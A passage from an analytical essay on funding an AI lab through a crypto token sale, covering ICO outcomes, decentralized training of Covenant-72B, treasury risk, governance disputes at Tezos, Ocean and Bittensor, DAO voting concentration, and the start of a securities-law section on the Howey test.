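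The timing would also have been bad for an OpenAI token sale. In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel credited SingularityNET's sale to six months of work on publicity, fundraising, token design and "legalese". If OpenAI had needed as long, its sale would have opened around July 2018. By then ether, which most buyers paid in, had fallen about two-thirds from its January peak, and it kept falling for the rest of the year.

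SingularityNET reported $361 million of demand for its token, ten times what it sold, and said it had capped individual contributions (press release reprinted by FinSMEs, 2017). People who expect to resell a token at a profit may ask for more than they want to keep, so the figure is probably too high. Even if SingularityNET had raised the full $361 million, that would have been less than 4% of $10 billion.

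According to Brockman's notes, OpenAI needed no more than $150 million for 2018. SingularityNET's $36 million would have covered about three months of that, while a sale on the scale of EOS would have covered 27 years at that rate. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion. A successful token sale in 2018 could therefore have paid for one of the world's leading AI labs for some time, even though $10 billion was probably out of reach.

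### What Block.one did with $4.1 billion

According to the SEC, Block.one told buyers that it would spend the money on general expenses and on developing software and promoting blockchains based on it. Those terms gave it wide discretion. BeInCrypto, a crypto news site, reports that Block.one spent millions on other projects, to the dismay of some in the industry. MEXC's *How $4.1B in EOS Investor Funds Ended Up* (2026), which relays only the account of an unnamed "market observer", says that Block.one bought 164,000 bitcoin and later listed Bullish, a crypto exchange, on the New York Stock Exchange at a value of $10 billion.

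EOS buyers did worse. The token's price fell from $14.64 when the network started in June 2018 to about $2.50 later, according to CryptoVantage's *What Happened to the Biggest ICOs of All Time*. A buyer who paid the average price of $4.56 and held on would have lost about 45%.

The money seems to have lasted very well, but mostly to Block.one's benefit. A charity could not have done the same, because it must use what it receives for its purpose. A lab whose for-profit subsidiary issued the token would have more freedom, so buyers have good reason to ask which entity holds the proceeds.

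Telegram kept its money for a much shorter time. In June 2020 it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion, about 72% of what it had raised, without having delivered any Grams to its buyers.

### How many issuers survived

EOS and Telegram were not typical sales. The average was about $12 million if the $12 billion is spread over 1,000 start-ups. *Initial Coin Offerings: Financing Growth with Cryptocurrency Token Sales* (Howell, Niessner and Yermack, 2020) examined more than 1,500 sales that together raised $12.9 billion. The paper counted issuers as successful if they hired more employees and stayed in business. Success was associated with disclosure, a credible commitment to the project and signs of quality.

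This is in slight tension with Hornuf and colleagues, who found that disclosure barely helped to predict fraud. Both results can be true, because a fraudulent project can copy an honest project's white paper, while among honest projects, those that plan carefully enough to disclose a lot may also last longer. A well-organized lab should therefore expect better odds of lasting than the average issuer, though it may not be able to prove beforehand that its odds are better.

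Benedetti and Kostovetsky used Twitter activity to estimate how many token issuers survived. They merged the records of five websites that tracked sales and added 96 early sales by hand, half of which appeared on none of the five, because leaving out forgotten failures would make the market look healthier. They found that only 44.2% of issuers' accounts were still active in the fifth month after the sale ended.

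| What the sale achieved | Issuers | Silent in the fifth month |
|---|---|---|
| No reported money and no exchange listing | 694 | 83% |
| Some money but no listing | 420 | 52% |
| A listing | 440 | 16% |

Silence on Twitter is a crude sign that a project has failed, because a team can work without posting or keep posting after the work has stopped. The paper describes "soft scams", in which the founders slowly abandon a project and keep most of the money. An occasional tweet would make such a project look active. The figures also cover only about four months, while a research lab needs money for years.

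The second row of the table is the most worrying for a lab, because about half of those issuers became inactive even though they had raised some money. Among listed issuers, 84% remained active, but part of the difference may be that exchanges chose the stronger projects. Howell and colleagues tried to separate this selection statistically from the effect of listing, and concluded that listing itself leads issuers to hire more people.

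### What buyers earned

Buyers did very well at first. In Benedetti and Kostovetsky's sample, tokens opened on exchanges at an average of 179% above their sale price, after an average wait of 16 days. Many tokens never reached an exchange, but the average return was still 82% after the researchers counted every token that failed to list within 60 days as a total loss and subtracted the general rise in crypto prices.

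For a lab, those gains are a cost. If it sold tokens for $100 million and they opened 179% higher, buyers would hold tokens worth $279 million, and the extra $179 million would have gone to them instead of to research. Some of that gap is the price of persuading people to back an unfinished project, and the rest is a pricing mistake. The study found that this underpricing shrank over time as issuers learned from earlier sales, and that it was much larger than the usual first-day gain on company shares.

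Prices kept rising after the listing, beating the wider crypto market by an average of 48% in the first 30 days of trading. But the sample ends in April 2018, before most of that year's slump. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli's *ICO investors* found that average returns were still positive nine months after each sale, but mostly because ether had risen. Buyers who paid in ether could have had much of that gain by keeping their ether.

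Kostovetsky said in Bloomberg's *Half of ICOs Die Within Four Months After Token Sales Finalized* that the safest strategy is to buy in the offering and sell on the first day of trading. A buyer who does this supplies money for about two weeks and never uses the product. This doesn't directly harm the lab, which keeps the money while someone else holds the token. But the new holder paid nearly three times the offering price, the lab received none of the difference, and the new holder will be angry if the price falls.

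### What AI projects have raised since 2025

Public token sales have supplied very little of the money behind the newer AI projects. Gensyn auctioned 300 million tokens in December 2025 and limited the price to a range that valued the whole supply at $1 million to $1 billion. The upper limit was 10 cents a token, so the sale could have raised at most $30 million. It raised roughly $12 million.

The upper limit matched the price of Gensyn's latest venture round, two months earlier. If the sale raised $12 million, the public paid about 4 cents a token, well under half the price the venture investors had agreed to. The public bidders may have judged the token's value more accurately. BlockEden's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, puts the market value of the tokens in circulation at launch at about $71.6 million, a fraction of Bittensor's.

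The other projects raised more money from fewer people. Sentient raised $85 million in its seed round. Nous Research had raised about $70 million by July 2026, when it was finalizing a round of at least $75 million, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). That would bring its total to about $145 million, or about $160 million if the $90 million round that closed in October was the same one. Prime Intellect's $130 million round, led by the venture firm Radical Ventures, valued the company at $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). The round brought the company's total above $150 million (Intel Capital).

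Including about $78 million for Gensyn, these four projects have raised about $460 million, counting Nous's round at its July size. Only Gensyn's $12 million, between 2% and 3% of the total, clearly came from a public sale, though Sentient's planned sale may have added something. The prospect of a token did help Nous raise money, since Paradigm's $50 million investment was priced on one. But Nous's investors were betting that the token would be worth something, and the later rounds at Nous and Prime Intellect did not depend on a token.

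This suggests that a token now works mostly as an extra incentive for venture investors. That may still be useful to a lab, but the argument that tokens replace investors with a large, scattered public then mostly no longer applies.

### Models trained through token networks

A token can also pay for training directly, by rewarding people who contribute chips. The largest model made this way is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it over the ordinary internet and coordinated the work through Bittensor's blockchain. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and leave at will, and at least 70 participants contributed.

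Training across the internet is hard because the chips in a data center exchange their results constantly, over connections far faster than any a contributor could rent. The Covenant team had each participant work alone for 20 minutes, or 30 training steps, on a separate copy of the model. The participant then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to its copy, in compressed form, and carried the rest over to the next round. This cut the traffic by a factor of more than 146. Exchanging the results took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier and much smaller model.

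The team also had to avoid paying people for useless or copied work. A validator program tested a sample of the submissions by measuring how much each one improved the model on a small batch of text. It gave a negative score to any participant whose update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them. Up to 20 of the best submissions went into the model in each round, and none could count for much more than the others.

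The network still depends on large companies and rich participants. Submissions passed through storage rented from Cloudflare, and each participant was expected to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A machine with eight of them sells for several hundred thousand dollars. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, or about 135 chips at eight each. For a while, fewer took part than planned, and the team had to adjust the training schedule to reach its target. For comparison, Sutskever told Musk in a 2017 email published by OpenAI that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 chips, although a modern chip does far more than one from 2017.

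Lidin and colleagues give no cost, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text, and each participant processed about 11.8 million per round. The validator accepted work from an average of 16.9 participants per round, so the run needed around 5,500 rounds, or about 80 days. Including those whose work was rejected, an average of 24.4 participants were active at any time, each with eight chips. That comes to about 380,000 chip-hours, or a little over $1 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The estimate excludes failed experiments, staff and any profit the participants earned.

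The results are good for the price. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, without being shown worked examples, on three standard tests. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Parameters | Trained | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
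| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Over the internet | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Consilience (Nous) | 40 billion | Over the internet | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Over the internet | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 (LLM360) | 65 billion | In a data center | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | 70 billion | In a data center | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, whose questions have four possible answers, although the version tested was an early one from an unfinished project. Covenant-72B matches the two data-center models overall, after training on about half as much text as Meta's. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models differ in their data and training methods. The version of Covenant-72B tuned for conversation scored highest on following instructions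 and competition math, but well below K2 on school-level math problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

Those models are old, though. Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B. Given a few worked examples first, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and Covenant's conversational version scored 67.4% three years later. By 2026 the leading labs had largely stopped reporting MMLU, because their models answered around nine in ten questions correctly and the test no longer distinguished them. On competition mathematics, Covenant scored 26.3%, while OpenAI's reasoning models were already above 90% in 2024.

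Of the three internet-trained models, only Covenant-72B shows that payment through a token network can recruit strangers and keep enough of them working for months. Prime Intellect and Nous, which trained the other two, approved their participants beforehand. Covenant-72B doesn't show that the same method could produce a frontier model, which would take thousands of times as many chip-hours and many experiments that nobody outside the lab would know how to reward.

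### What the leading labs spend

Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, roughly a hundred times the estimate for Covenant-72B, and a training run is only a small part of what a lab spends. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and experiments. At that rate, the EOS sale would have paid for seven months of OpenAI's computing, SingularityNET's sale for less than two days and Gensyn's for about 15 hours. All the money Nous has raised would have lasted a little over a week.

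The gap has widened since. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, more than seven times what Block.one raised in a year. The same month, OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, about nine times the total raised by all the token sales in Benedetti and Kostovetsky's sample. Anthropic had announced plans for $50 billion of American data centers in November 2025. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030.

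No token sale has raised even a twentieth as much as OpenAI's round. Supporters could point out that no leading lab has ever sold a token, and that traders in Altman's WLD have paid for even a loose association with OpenAI. A token from a famous lab could well break the EOS record. But a lab that famous can also raise equity on good terms, so it has the least need for a token.

Suppose a small institute employs 30 researchers at $300,000 each and spends another $5 million a year on computing, for a total of $14 million a year. The $36 million that SingularityNET raised from the public in 2017 would last it more than two and a half years, which is enough for useful safety research on other people's models. Gensyn's more recent $12 million would last ten months. Single donors have given sums of this size, and MIRI's anonymous donor gave more than Gensyn's sale raised.

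### A treasury in the lab's own token

A token sale also leaves the issuer with a reserve of unsold tokens, which is a less reliable source of funding than cash. For example, a lab with $40 million in cash and $60 million in its own token appears to have 25 months of funding if it spends $4 million a month. If the token falls by 80%, about as much as EOS did, the $60 million becomes $12 million. The lab then has $52 million, enough for 13 months at the same rate of spending.

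Thirteen months is still too optimistic, because it assumes the lab can sell its tokens without affecting the price. An exchange matches a seller with the highest standing offers to buy first, so a large sale uses up the best offers and the remaining tokens sell for less. The lab's wallets are usually public, so traders can see tokens moving to an exchange and sell first. Other holders may also correctly take the sale as a sign that the lab is short of money.

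As the price falls, the lab has to sell more tokens to raise the same amount. At $1 a token, it would sell 4 million tokens to pay a month's bills. At 20 cents it would have to sell 20 million, a third of the 60 million it holds. Suppose it spends its cash first, which takes ten months, and then starts to sell at 20 cents. Suppose each month's sales fetch an average of 10% less than the price at the start of the month and leave the price 20% lower. The lab would sell about 22 million tokens in the first month and 28 million in the second. The last 10 million would raise about $1.2 million, and the lab would run out of money early in the third month of selling.

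| Assumption about the tokens | What they bring in | How long the treasury lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at today's price | $60 million | 25 months |
| Price falls 80%, sales don't affect it | $12 million | 13 months |
| Price falls 80%, sales push it lower | About $9 million | Just over 12 months |
| All sold at the start, at 45% of the quoted value | $27 million | Nearly 17 months |

The last row uses the share of the quoted value that CryptoRelief recovered when Wintermute sold SHIB tokens on its behalf. SHIB had a large market with eager buyers at the time, and a lab's token might sell for a smaller share. So the lab probably never had 25 months of funding, even on the day when the quoted price was correct.

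How much a lab's selling lowers the token's price depends on how much other people trade. In Benedetti and Kostovetsky's sample, trading in the average token came to about $3 million a day in its first month. A lab selling $4 million a month would make up about 4% of that, which the market could absorb. But trading tends to dry up when a price collapses. If trading also fell by 80%, the lab's sales would make up more than a fifth of the total. Benedetti and Kostovetsky also found that a token's daily return was about 0.3% higher for every tweet its issuer posted that day, which adds to the temptation to announce good news.

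Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, is a recent but imperfect example. It left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, after a dispute with the network's co-founder (The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026)). The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from about $338 to about $253 overnight, losing close to $900 million in market value. Blockport's *Bittensor TAO Drops 25% After Covenant AI Exit, Governance Fight* relays reports that Covenant sold about 37,000 TAO, worth more than $10 million, and that this added to the fall.

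The quarrel itself caused most of the loss, because the sale was too small to explain it. A loss of $900 million at $85 a token implies that about 10.6 million tokens were in circulation, and the 37,000 sold were about a third of 1% of those. Anyone else who was paying for research out of a reserve of TAO lost a quarter of its value that night, even if they had no part in the quarrel.

The simplest protection is for the board to value the lab's own tokens at zero when it plans spending. In the example, that leaves $40 million, enough for ten months. The directors would start looking for money or cutting costs while the tokens could still be sold at a worthwhile price, and any money from selling them would be extra.

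## Who controls a project after a token sale

A token sale may give someone other than the lab's directors control over how the project spends its money, and the directors need that control to plan around a falling token. Supporters say that a token without votes leaves the directors in charge, and the directors do usually keep legal control, which is the power to run the organization and choose its directors. But an issuing foundation with its own directors often holds the proceeds. Founders, large holders and exchanges can also have a great deal of practical influence without any formal power.

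### Tezos: a foundation with the money and founders with the code

The closest precedent for a nonprofit board holding the proceeds of a token sale is Tezos, a blockchain that a married couple, Arthur and Kathleen Breitman, designed to rival Ethereum. In July 2017 the project raised $232 million in bitcoin and ether in 13 days, the largest token sale until then. The money went to a foundation the Breitmans had set up in Zug, Switzerland. Buyers formally made non-refundable donations to the foundation and expected to receive a new coin, the "tezzie", once the network started.

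The foundation controlled the money, and its board had three members, with Johann Gevers as president. The Breitmans' company, Dynamic Ledger Solutions, owned the code, and the foundation was supposed to buy the company eventually. CoinGeek reports that the company's shareholders would receive 8.5% of the contributions, about $20 million at the time of the sale, and 10% of the tokens, vesting monthly over four years. They would get nothing until the network launched. This gave the Breitmans a good reason to finish the work, but it also left the code and the money with separate organizations during development.

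The two sides fell out within three months. At a meeting on September 21, Gevers said the Breitmans' involvement in his work was incompatible with the foundation's independence. In October the Breitmans' lawyer sent the other two directors a 46-page letter accusing Gevers of self-dealing and demanding his removal. *Is Tezos in Trouble?* (Roberts, 2017) reports that Kathleen Breitman publicly accused Gevers of missing deadlines, failing to hire staff and seeking a bonus worth $1.5 million while telling his fellow directors it was worth $300,000. The article also reports Gevers's public accusation that the Breitmans had tried to take over the foundation and had delayed the project by months.

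The Breitmans had created the foundation but could not dismiss its president, Gevers. Guido Schmitz-Krummacher, a director who resigned in December, told Neghaiwi, Irrera and Stecklow that Swiss rules required an important reason for a dismissal, and that the foundation's inquiry had found no proof of wrongdoing by the time he left. He said the Breitmans had supplied no further evidence and had tried to pressure him, and he blamed them for delays in writing the code. He was not a neutral witness, since the Breitmans' letter had asked him to remove a colleague, but nobody seems to have proved the accusations against Gevers.

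Meanwhile, Gevers refused to release funds to the developers or to resign, according to BreakerMag. De (2018), in *Tezos Board Reshuffled As Johann Gevers Steps Down*, wrote that the $232 million had effectively been in limbo since the fall. The foundation's auditor quit in December, and its law firm complained that Swiss foundation law was "old, inflexible and stupid", according to finews.asia's *Tezos*. An AI lab with a payroll could hardly wait that long. If it spent $4 million a month, it would need $16 million from other sources to last four months without the proceeds.

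By January 2018, buyers, who still had no coins, had filed at least six class actions in the United States, alleging fraud and breaches of securities law. The Breitmans wanted the foundation to cover their legal costs, according to a Reuters report that the law firm Anderson Kill reposted as *Tezos founders push for legal bailout from Swiss foundation* (2017). Buyers would then have indirectly paid to defend the people they were suing. The foundation had not agreed when Reuters published the report.

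One buyer, Ryan Jesperson, a former financial technology executive from Utah, started a petition to oust Gevers. In February 2018 he set up a rival body, the T2 Foundation, and planned to ask the Swiss supervisory authority for the power to pay out the money. Its council included Olaf Carlson-Wee, who managed the crypto hedge fund Polychain and had invested in Tezos. On February 18 Kathleen Breitman told an audience in Los Angeles that her company planned on "going rogue" and would release the coins within weeks.

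Four days later Gevers and the last of the other original directors stepped down. Jesperson became president, and another member of the T2 board joined him, as Wieczner (2018) reported in *Tezos Finally Plans to Launch ICO Coin After Ousting Swiss Foundation Head*. The foundation said Gevers had left voluntarily. The price of claims on the unreleased coin, which had reportedly dropped 75% when the quarrel became public, rose by more than 10%.

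The network formally launched in September 2018, about ten months after the date the team had given buyers. In 2020 a federal judge approved a $25 million settlement of the lawsuits, so the court never ruled on the securities claims. *Tezos Legal Settlement Gets Final OK, Ending 3-Year Court Battle* (Irrera and Stecklow, 2020) reported that the foundation paid the whole sum and more than $8.5 million of it went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The foundation could easily afford this, since by then it listed assets of $635 million.

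The Tezos case suggests that a board can lose control of a project after a token sale. The buyers had no votes and were legally donors, yet little more than seven months after the sale all three original directors had gone and one of the buyers was president. No court ordered the change. The buyers and founders brought it about through publicity, lawsuits, a rival foundation and a threat to launch without the board.

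In the foundation's defense, neither side stole the money. Gevers's power to refuse payments was also reasonable, because a foundation without it can't protect the funds. But the project had no quick way to settle whether a refusal was justified. An established charity with a larger board would probably handle such a dispute better than a new foundation with three directors. Even so, a US lab that put its proceeds in a separate foundation could end up in the same deadlock, with a state attorney general as the outside authority.

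### Ocean Protocol and the "community" tokens

In March 2024 SingularityNET, which held one of the first AI token sales, formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, which develops AI software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which builds data marketplaces. They agreed to merge their tokens, with Fetch.ai's FET as the common token, but their organizations remained separate. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), each project would keep its own leadership, team and treasury, and the proposed council consisted of four founders, two of them from Ocean.

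When projects share a token but keep separate treasuries, each has an incentive to sell its reserve, because it keeps all the proceeds while everyone who holds the token bears the fall in price that a large sale causes. People who had bought SingularityNET's token and accepted the merger therefore depended on what Ocean did with its reserves.

Ocean set aside 719.1 million OCEAN tokens, 51% of the supply, for community incentives, according to its 2023 technical note. The project's white paper described OceanDAO as "community-driven", with voting open to people who locked up their tokens. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions by token votes, usually recorded on a blockchain.

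In June 2025 OceanDAO moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity whose only director was Ocean co-founder Bruce Pon. On July 1 it swapped 661 million OCEAN for FET. These details come from ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, which attributes them to Ocean's own post. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces crypto wallets, counted about 286 million FET from the swap. It found that nearly 270 million of them, worth about $120 million, had gone to the crypto exchange Binance or to a private dealer by October 14, according to Unchained.

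On October 9 Ocean withdrew its directors and left the alliance. It said it needed independent economics for its token, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Forkast reports that Ocean also complained of pressure from Fetch.ai to convert tokens. In *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the remaining members called the exit an apparent breach of contract that had harmed the token's price. They suspended the "bridge", the program that let people exchange OCEAN for FET, and took legal advice on whether the community could vote to destroy the 110 million FET still set aside for OCEAN holders.

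More than 37,000 wallets still held about 270 million OCEAN tokens, according to Yellow. Their owners had taken no part in the dispute between two sets of founders that ended their right to convert the tokens.

Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of taking community tokens "unethically and unlawfully". In November 2025 Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a proposed class action in New York. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* reports their central claim that Ocean promised to reserve the tokens for rewards, misled people about OceanDAO's independence, and then converted and sold the tokens. The plaintiffs allege gains of more than $100 million.

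Ocean called the accusations "false, misleading, and libelous". It said OceanDAO had never signed the merger agreement and the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, not to the alliance. In February 2026 Ocean's co-founders argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*.

The $100 million claim is uncertain because a transfer to an exchange usually precedes a sale but doesn't prove one, and Ocean says that Ocean Expeditions raised only about $22.4 million for its community. Both sides also took paper losses. FET fell more than 10% as Fetch.ai pressed ahead with legal action, according to The Defiant's *FET Drops Over 10% as Fetchai Pushes Legal Action Against Ocean Protocol*, and OCEAN dropped to 23 cents on the day of the exit, according to Bùi (2025), in *Ocean Protocol Exits ASI Alliance*.

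The lawsuit depends mainly on whether OceanDAO was really independent. If it was, Ocean's foundation may not be responsible for what the DAO did, but if it was a label for the founders' own treasury, the promise to users looks much worse. The alliance asked Ocean to point to a token vote that authorized the conversion. The request is fair, although the alliance is a party to the dispute, and Ocean's replies to the press were about contracts and ownership instead.

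### Covenant AI and the keys to Bittensor

Founders can also keep technical control over a token without owning most of it. Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's subnets, which are separate markets that pay participants for a particular kind of work. When Covenant left in April 2026, its founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network himself while advertising it as decentralized.

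According to BTC-Echo's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant said that it had lost its subnets' token rewards and its moderation rights, that Bittensor had downgraded Covenant's infrastructure without its consent, and that conspicuous token sales during the dispute had put it under economic pressure. BTC-Echo found no independent confirmation.

TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that people in the community were also asking whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a $10 million "rug pull", crypto slang for insiders selling their tokens and abandoning a project. Covenant reportedly sold tokens as it left, which gives the suspicion of a rug pull some basis. The sale doesn't show that Dare's complaints were false, since someone who had really lost confidence in the network would also sell.

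Part of the complaint is easy to check. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* describes a network in which the Rao Foundation operates the machines that approve transactions, and only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the software. Ordinary holders of TAO can do neither. After Covenant left, people close to Steeves proposed tying ownership of a subnet to locked tokens. In June 2026 Steeves published a plan to decentralize the network fully by about December 2027.

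TAO recovered to $294 within hours, according to The Block. That was still about 13% below its price before Dare's statement, on a day when the wider crypto market rose.

A mission-driven lab might find Bittensor's arrangement attractive because the token circulates widely while a small group keeps the final say. But Bittensor had promised that a small group would not hold this control, and the market reacted badly when a prominent member accused it of breaking that promise. A lab could at least avoid this accusation by telling buyers plainly that they would have no say, though it would give up one of the reasons people buy such tokens.

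### What happens when token holders vote

Some labs may want to give holders a vote, either to attract buyers or to share power over AI more widely. Voting power is usually concentrated in the many DAOs that researchers have studied, most of which run financial services. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) reports that in 17 of the 21 DAOs it covers, fewer than ten participants controlled enough votes to decide any proposal. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) reports high concentration at all four large projects it examined: Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap.

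Most holders don't vote. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites turnout as low as 20–30% of holders on critical proposals, and routine ones probably attract fewer voters. Voting often costs a transaction fee, and *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites evidence that turnout falls as fees rise. The paper also mentions people who held tokens only for the length of a single vote, apparently just to influence the result.

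Suppose a lab issues 1 billion tokens and the public holds half of them. If holders of 10% of those 500 million tokens vote, they cast 50 million votes. If insiders abstain, one holder with just over 50 million tokens, slightly more than 5% of the supply, can outvote all the other public voters combined. If that holder's tokens are part of the public half, and 10% of the rest vote, about 45 million tokens are enough. The table uses this second calculation.

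| Turnout among the other public tokens | Tokens one holder needs | Share of total supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 24 million | 2.4% |
| 10% | About 45 million | 4.5% |
| 25% | 100 million | 10% |
| 50% | About 167 million | 16.7% |

At 20 cents a token, 50 million tokens would cost at least $10 million. If the vote controlled a treasury with $100 million in cash, a buyer could profit by voting to send the money to their own company, even if the tokens became worthless afterwards.

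Insiders could stop this by voting the other half of the supply, but then they would win every contested vote and the public would have little say. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that founders, developers and others with a role in the project already had enough votes on average to decide matters alone in 7.54% of 872 DAOs. *Strategic Vote Timing* reports that such insiders had decided at least one proposal in 20.4% of them. Insiders don't dominate most DAOs outright, but they may still decide votes when few others take part.

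The usual remedy for low turnout is delegation, which lets holders who don't want to follow every proposal lend their votes to someone who does. This often creates another small group of powerful voters. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points out that the popular voting site Tally lets users rank delegates by voting power, by the number of accounts that have chosen them, or at random. None of these rankings is based on what delegates believe, and the first two steer holders towards delegates who are already powerful.

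People who write proposals also have an advantage. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) links votes to the choice of the proposal's author, the stance of each option and its position on the ballot. This association doesn't prove that the wording changed anyone's mind, since authors may propose what most voters already want. *Slaying the Dragon* also cites a finding that managers of proposals earned 9.5% above the market by trading on what they knew, while other voters made no significant short-term gain. An AI lab could expect the same problem if token holders voted on when to release a model.

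Exchanges have influence too, because they hold many customers' tokens in their own wallets. In March 2020 Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with customers' tokens and helped Justin Sun, who had just bought the company behind the Steem blockchain, replace the operators that token holders had elected. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes. Exchanges also decide which tokens the public can easily trade. When Ocean left the alliance, it had to invite exchanges that had removed its token to consider relisting it.

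### What equity investors get instead

Large venture investors often negotiate a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company, in addition to votes or a board seat. Token buyers normally have no say in choosing directors, which is why Musk's 2017 demand for initial control of OpenAI came up in talks about shares and had no equivalent in the coin plan.

| What the holder can do | Venture investor | Token holder with votes | Token holder without votes |
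|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | Often one or more seats | Rarely | No |
| Influence spending | Vetoes over major decisions | Votes on the treasury, if the terms allow | No |
| See the finances | Regular reports under the contract | Public wallets and whatever the issuer publishes | The same |
| Get out | Hard before a sale or stock listing | At any time, at the market price | The same |

Formally, a token without votes gives away much less control than shares do. But a lab can also sell shares with few rights, as Anthropic did when it sold FTX a non-voting stake. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors while owning only about a quarter of it. So a token helps a lab keep legal control mainly when its only equity offers come with board seats.

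Equity investors can also raise a disagreement with the board in private, and their representatives on the board owe duties to the organization, while token holders generally owe it nothing. The Tezos buyers had no meetings or votes, so they used petitions and lawsuits, which harmed the project more than a private complaint from a shareholder would have.

### Safeguards for the proceeds

A board that still wants to sell a token can reduce these risks if it settles the rules before anyone pays. Any rule change after the sale will favor one side of whatever dispute is under way.

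| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No governance rights for the token | A holder with about 5% of the supply decides how to spend the treasury | Holders can't check a bad board, and some buyers lose interest |
| Independent custody, with signers from several organizations | One founder or director moves or blocks the money alone | Fees and slower payments |
| Staged release of funds | Founders spend everything early, or a president withholds the payroll | A fixed schedule may not suit a research budget |
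| Conflict rules | Directors vote on their own pay, or on buying a company they own | Fewer directors can vote |
| A rule for filling vacancies and breaking deadlocks | Resignations leave a board too small or too divided to act | An outsider gains some power |
| A published record of who controls each entity and wallet | Founders later dispute who owns the "community" tokens | Less privacy for the people who hold the keys |

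Staged release works best if payments continue unless someone stops them. Suppose an issuing foundation holds $48 million and sends the lab $2 million on the first of every month, unless four of its five directors vote to suspend payment. A president who fell out with the founders could not stop salaries by refusing to sign. The founders could not take more than $2 million a month, and if the directors discovered a fraud after six payments, the foundation would still hold $36 million. In the Tezos dispute, by contrast, the developers got nothing until the people in charge agreed to pay.

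Custody has to be independent of both the founders and the foundation's president. A bank or professional custodian can check that the right people have approved a payment, but the directors still have to judge whether the budget is sensible. If all the directors also sit on the lab's board, the lab will never face a freeze, but nobody independent will be checking its spending. A reasonable compromise would give the lab a minority of the foundation's board seats and let an outside body, such as a university or an established charity, fill the others when they become vacant.

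Conflict-of-interest rules should cover founders as well as directors. Gevers's alleged bonus caused the scandal at Tezos, but the Breitmans stood to receive much more when the foundation bought their company. They had disclosed the terms and may well have earned the money, but both they and Gevers had a personal interest in the foundation's decisions. A lab could require independent directors to approve any payment to a founder or for a founder's legal costs, so that people who sue over the sale don't automatically pay for the founders' defense.

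Selling a token without votes is the simplest protection against a hostile buyer, but it depends on the issuer describing the token accurately. A lab that sold such a token while its founders talked about community ownership would invite the complaint that Covenant made about Bittensor. Holders without votes could still sell, sue or campaign to replace the directors. That is how the buyers of Tezos, who had no votes, got one of their own as president.

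## Securities law and charity law

A nonprofit lab that sold a prepaid compute token in the United States would have to satisfy both securities law and charity law. Securities law protects the token's buyers, and both they and the SEC can sue to enforce it. Charity law protects the lab's charitable purpose, and state attorneys general and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforce it.

### The Howey test

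Anyone who offers a security to the US public must either qualify for an exemption or register the offering with the SEC, which involves audited accounts and a long disclosure document. If the seller does neither, buyers can demand their money back. Shares and bonds are securities. A more unusual arrangement also counts if it is an "investment contract", a term that Congress left undefined and the Supreme Court defined in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co. in 1946.

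The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove to people who mostly had no wish to farm. It also offered them a contract under which a related company looked after the trees and paid them a share of the profits. The Court held that the company was selling an investment and not just land. An investment contract exists when

1. a person invests money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with a reasonable expectation of profit
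4. that comes from the efforts of others.

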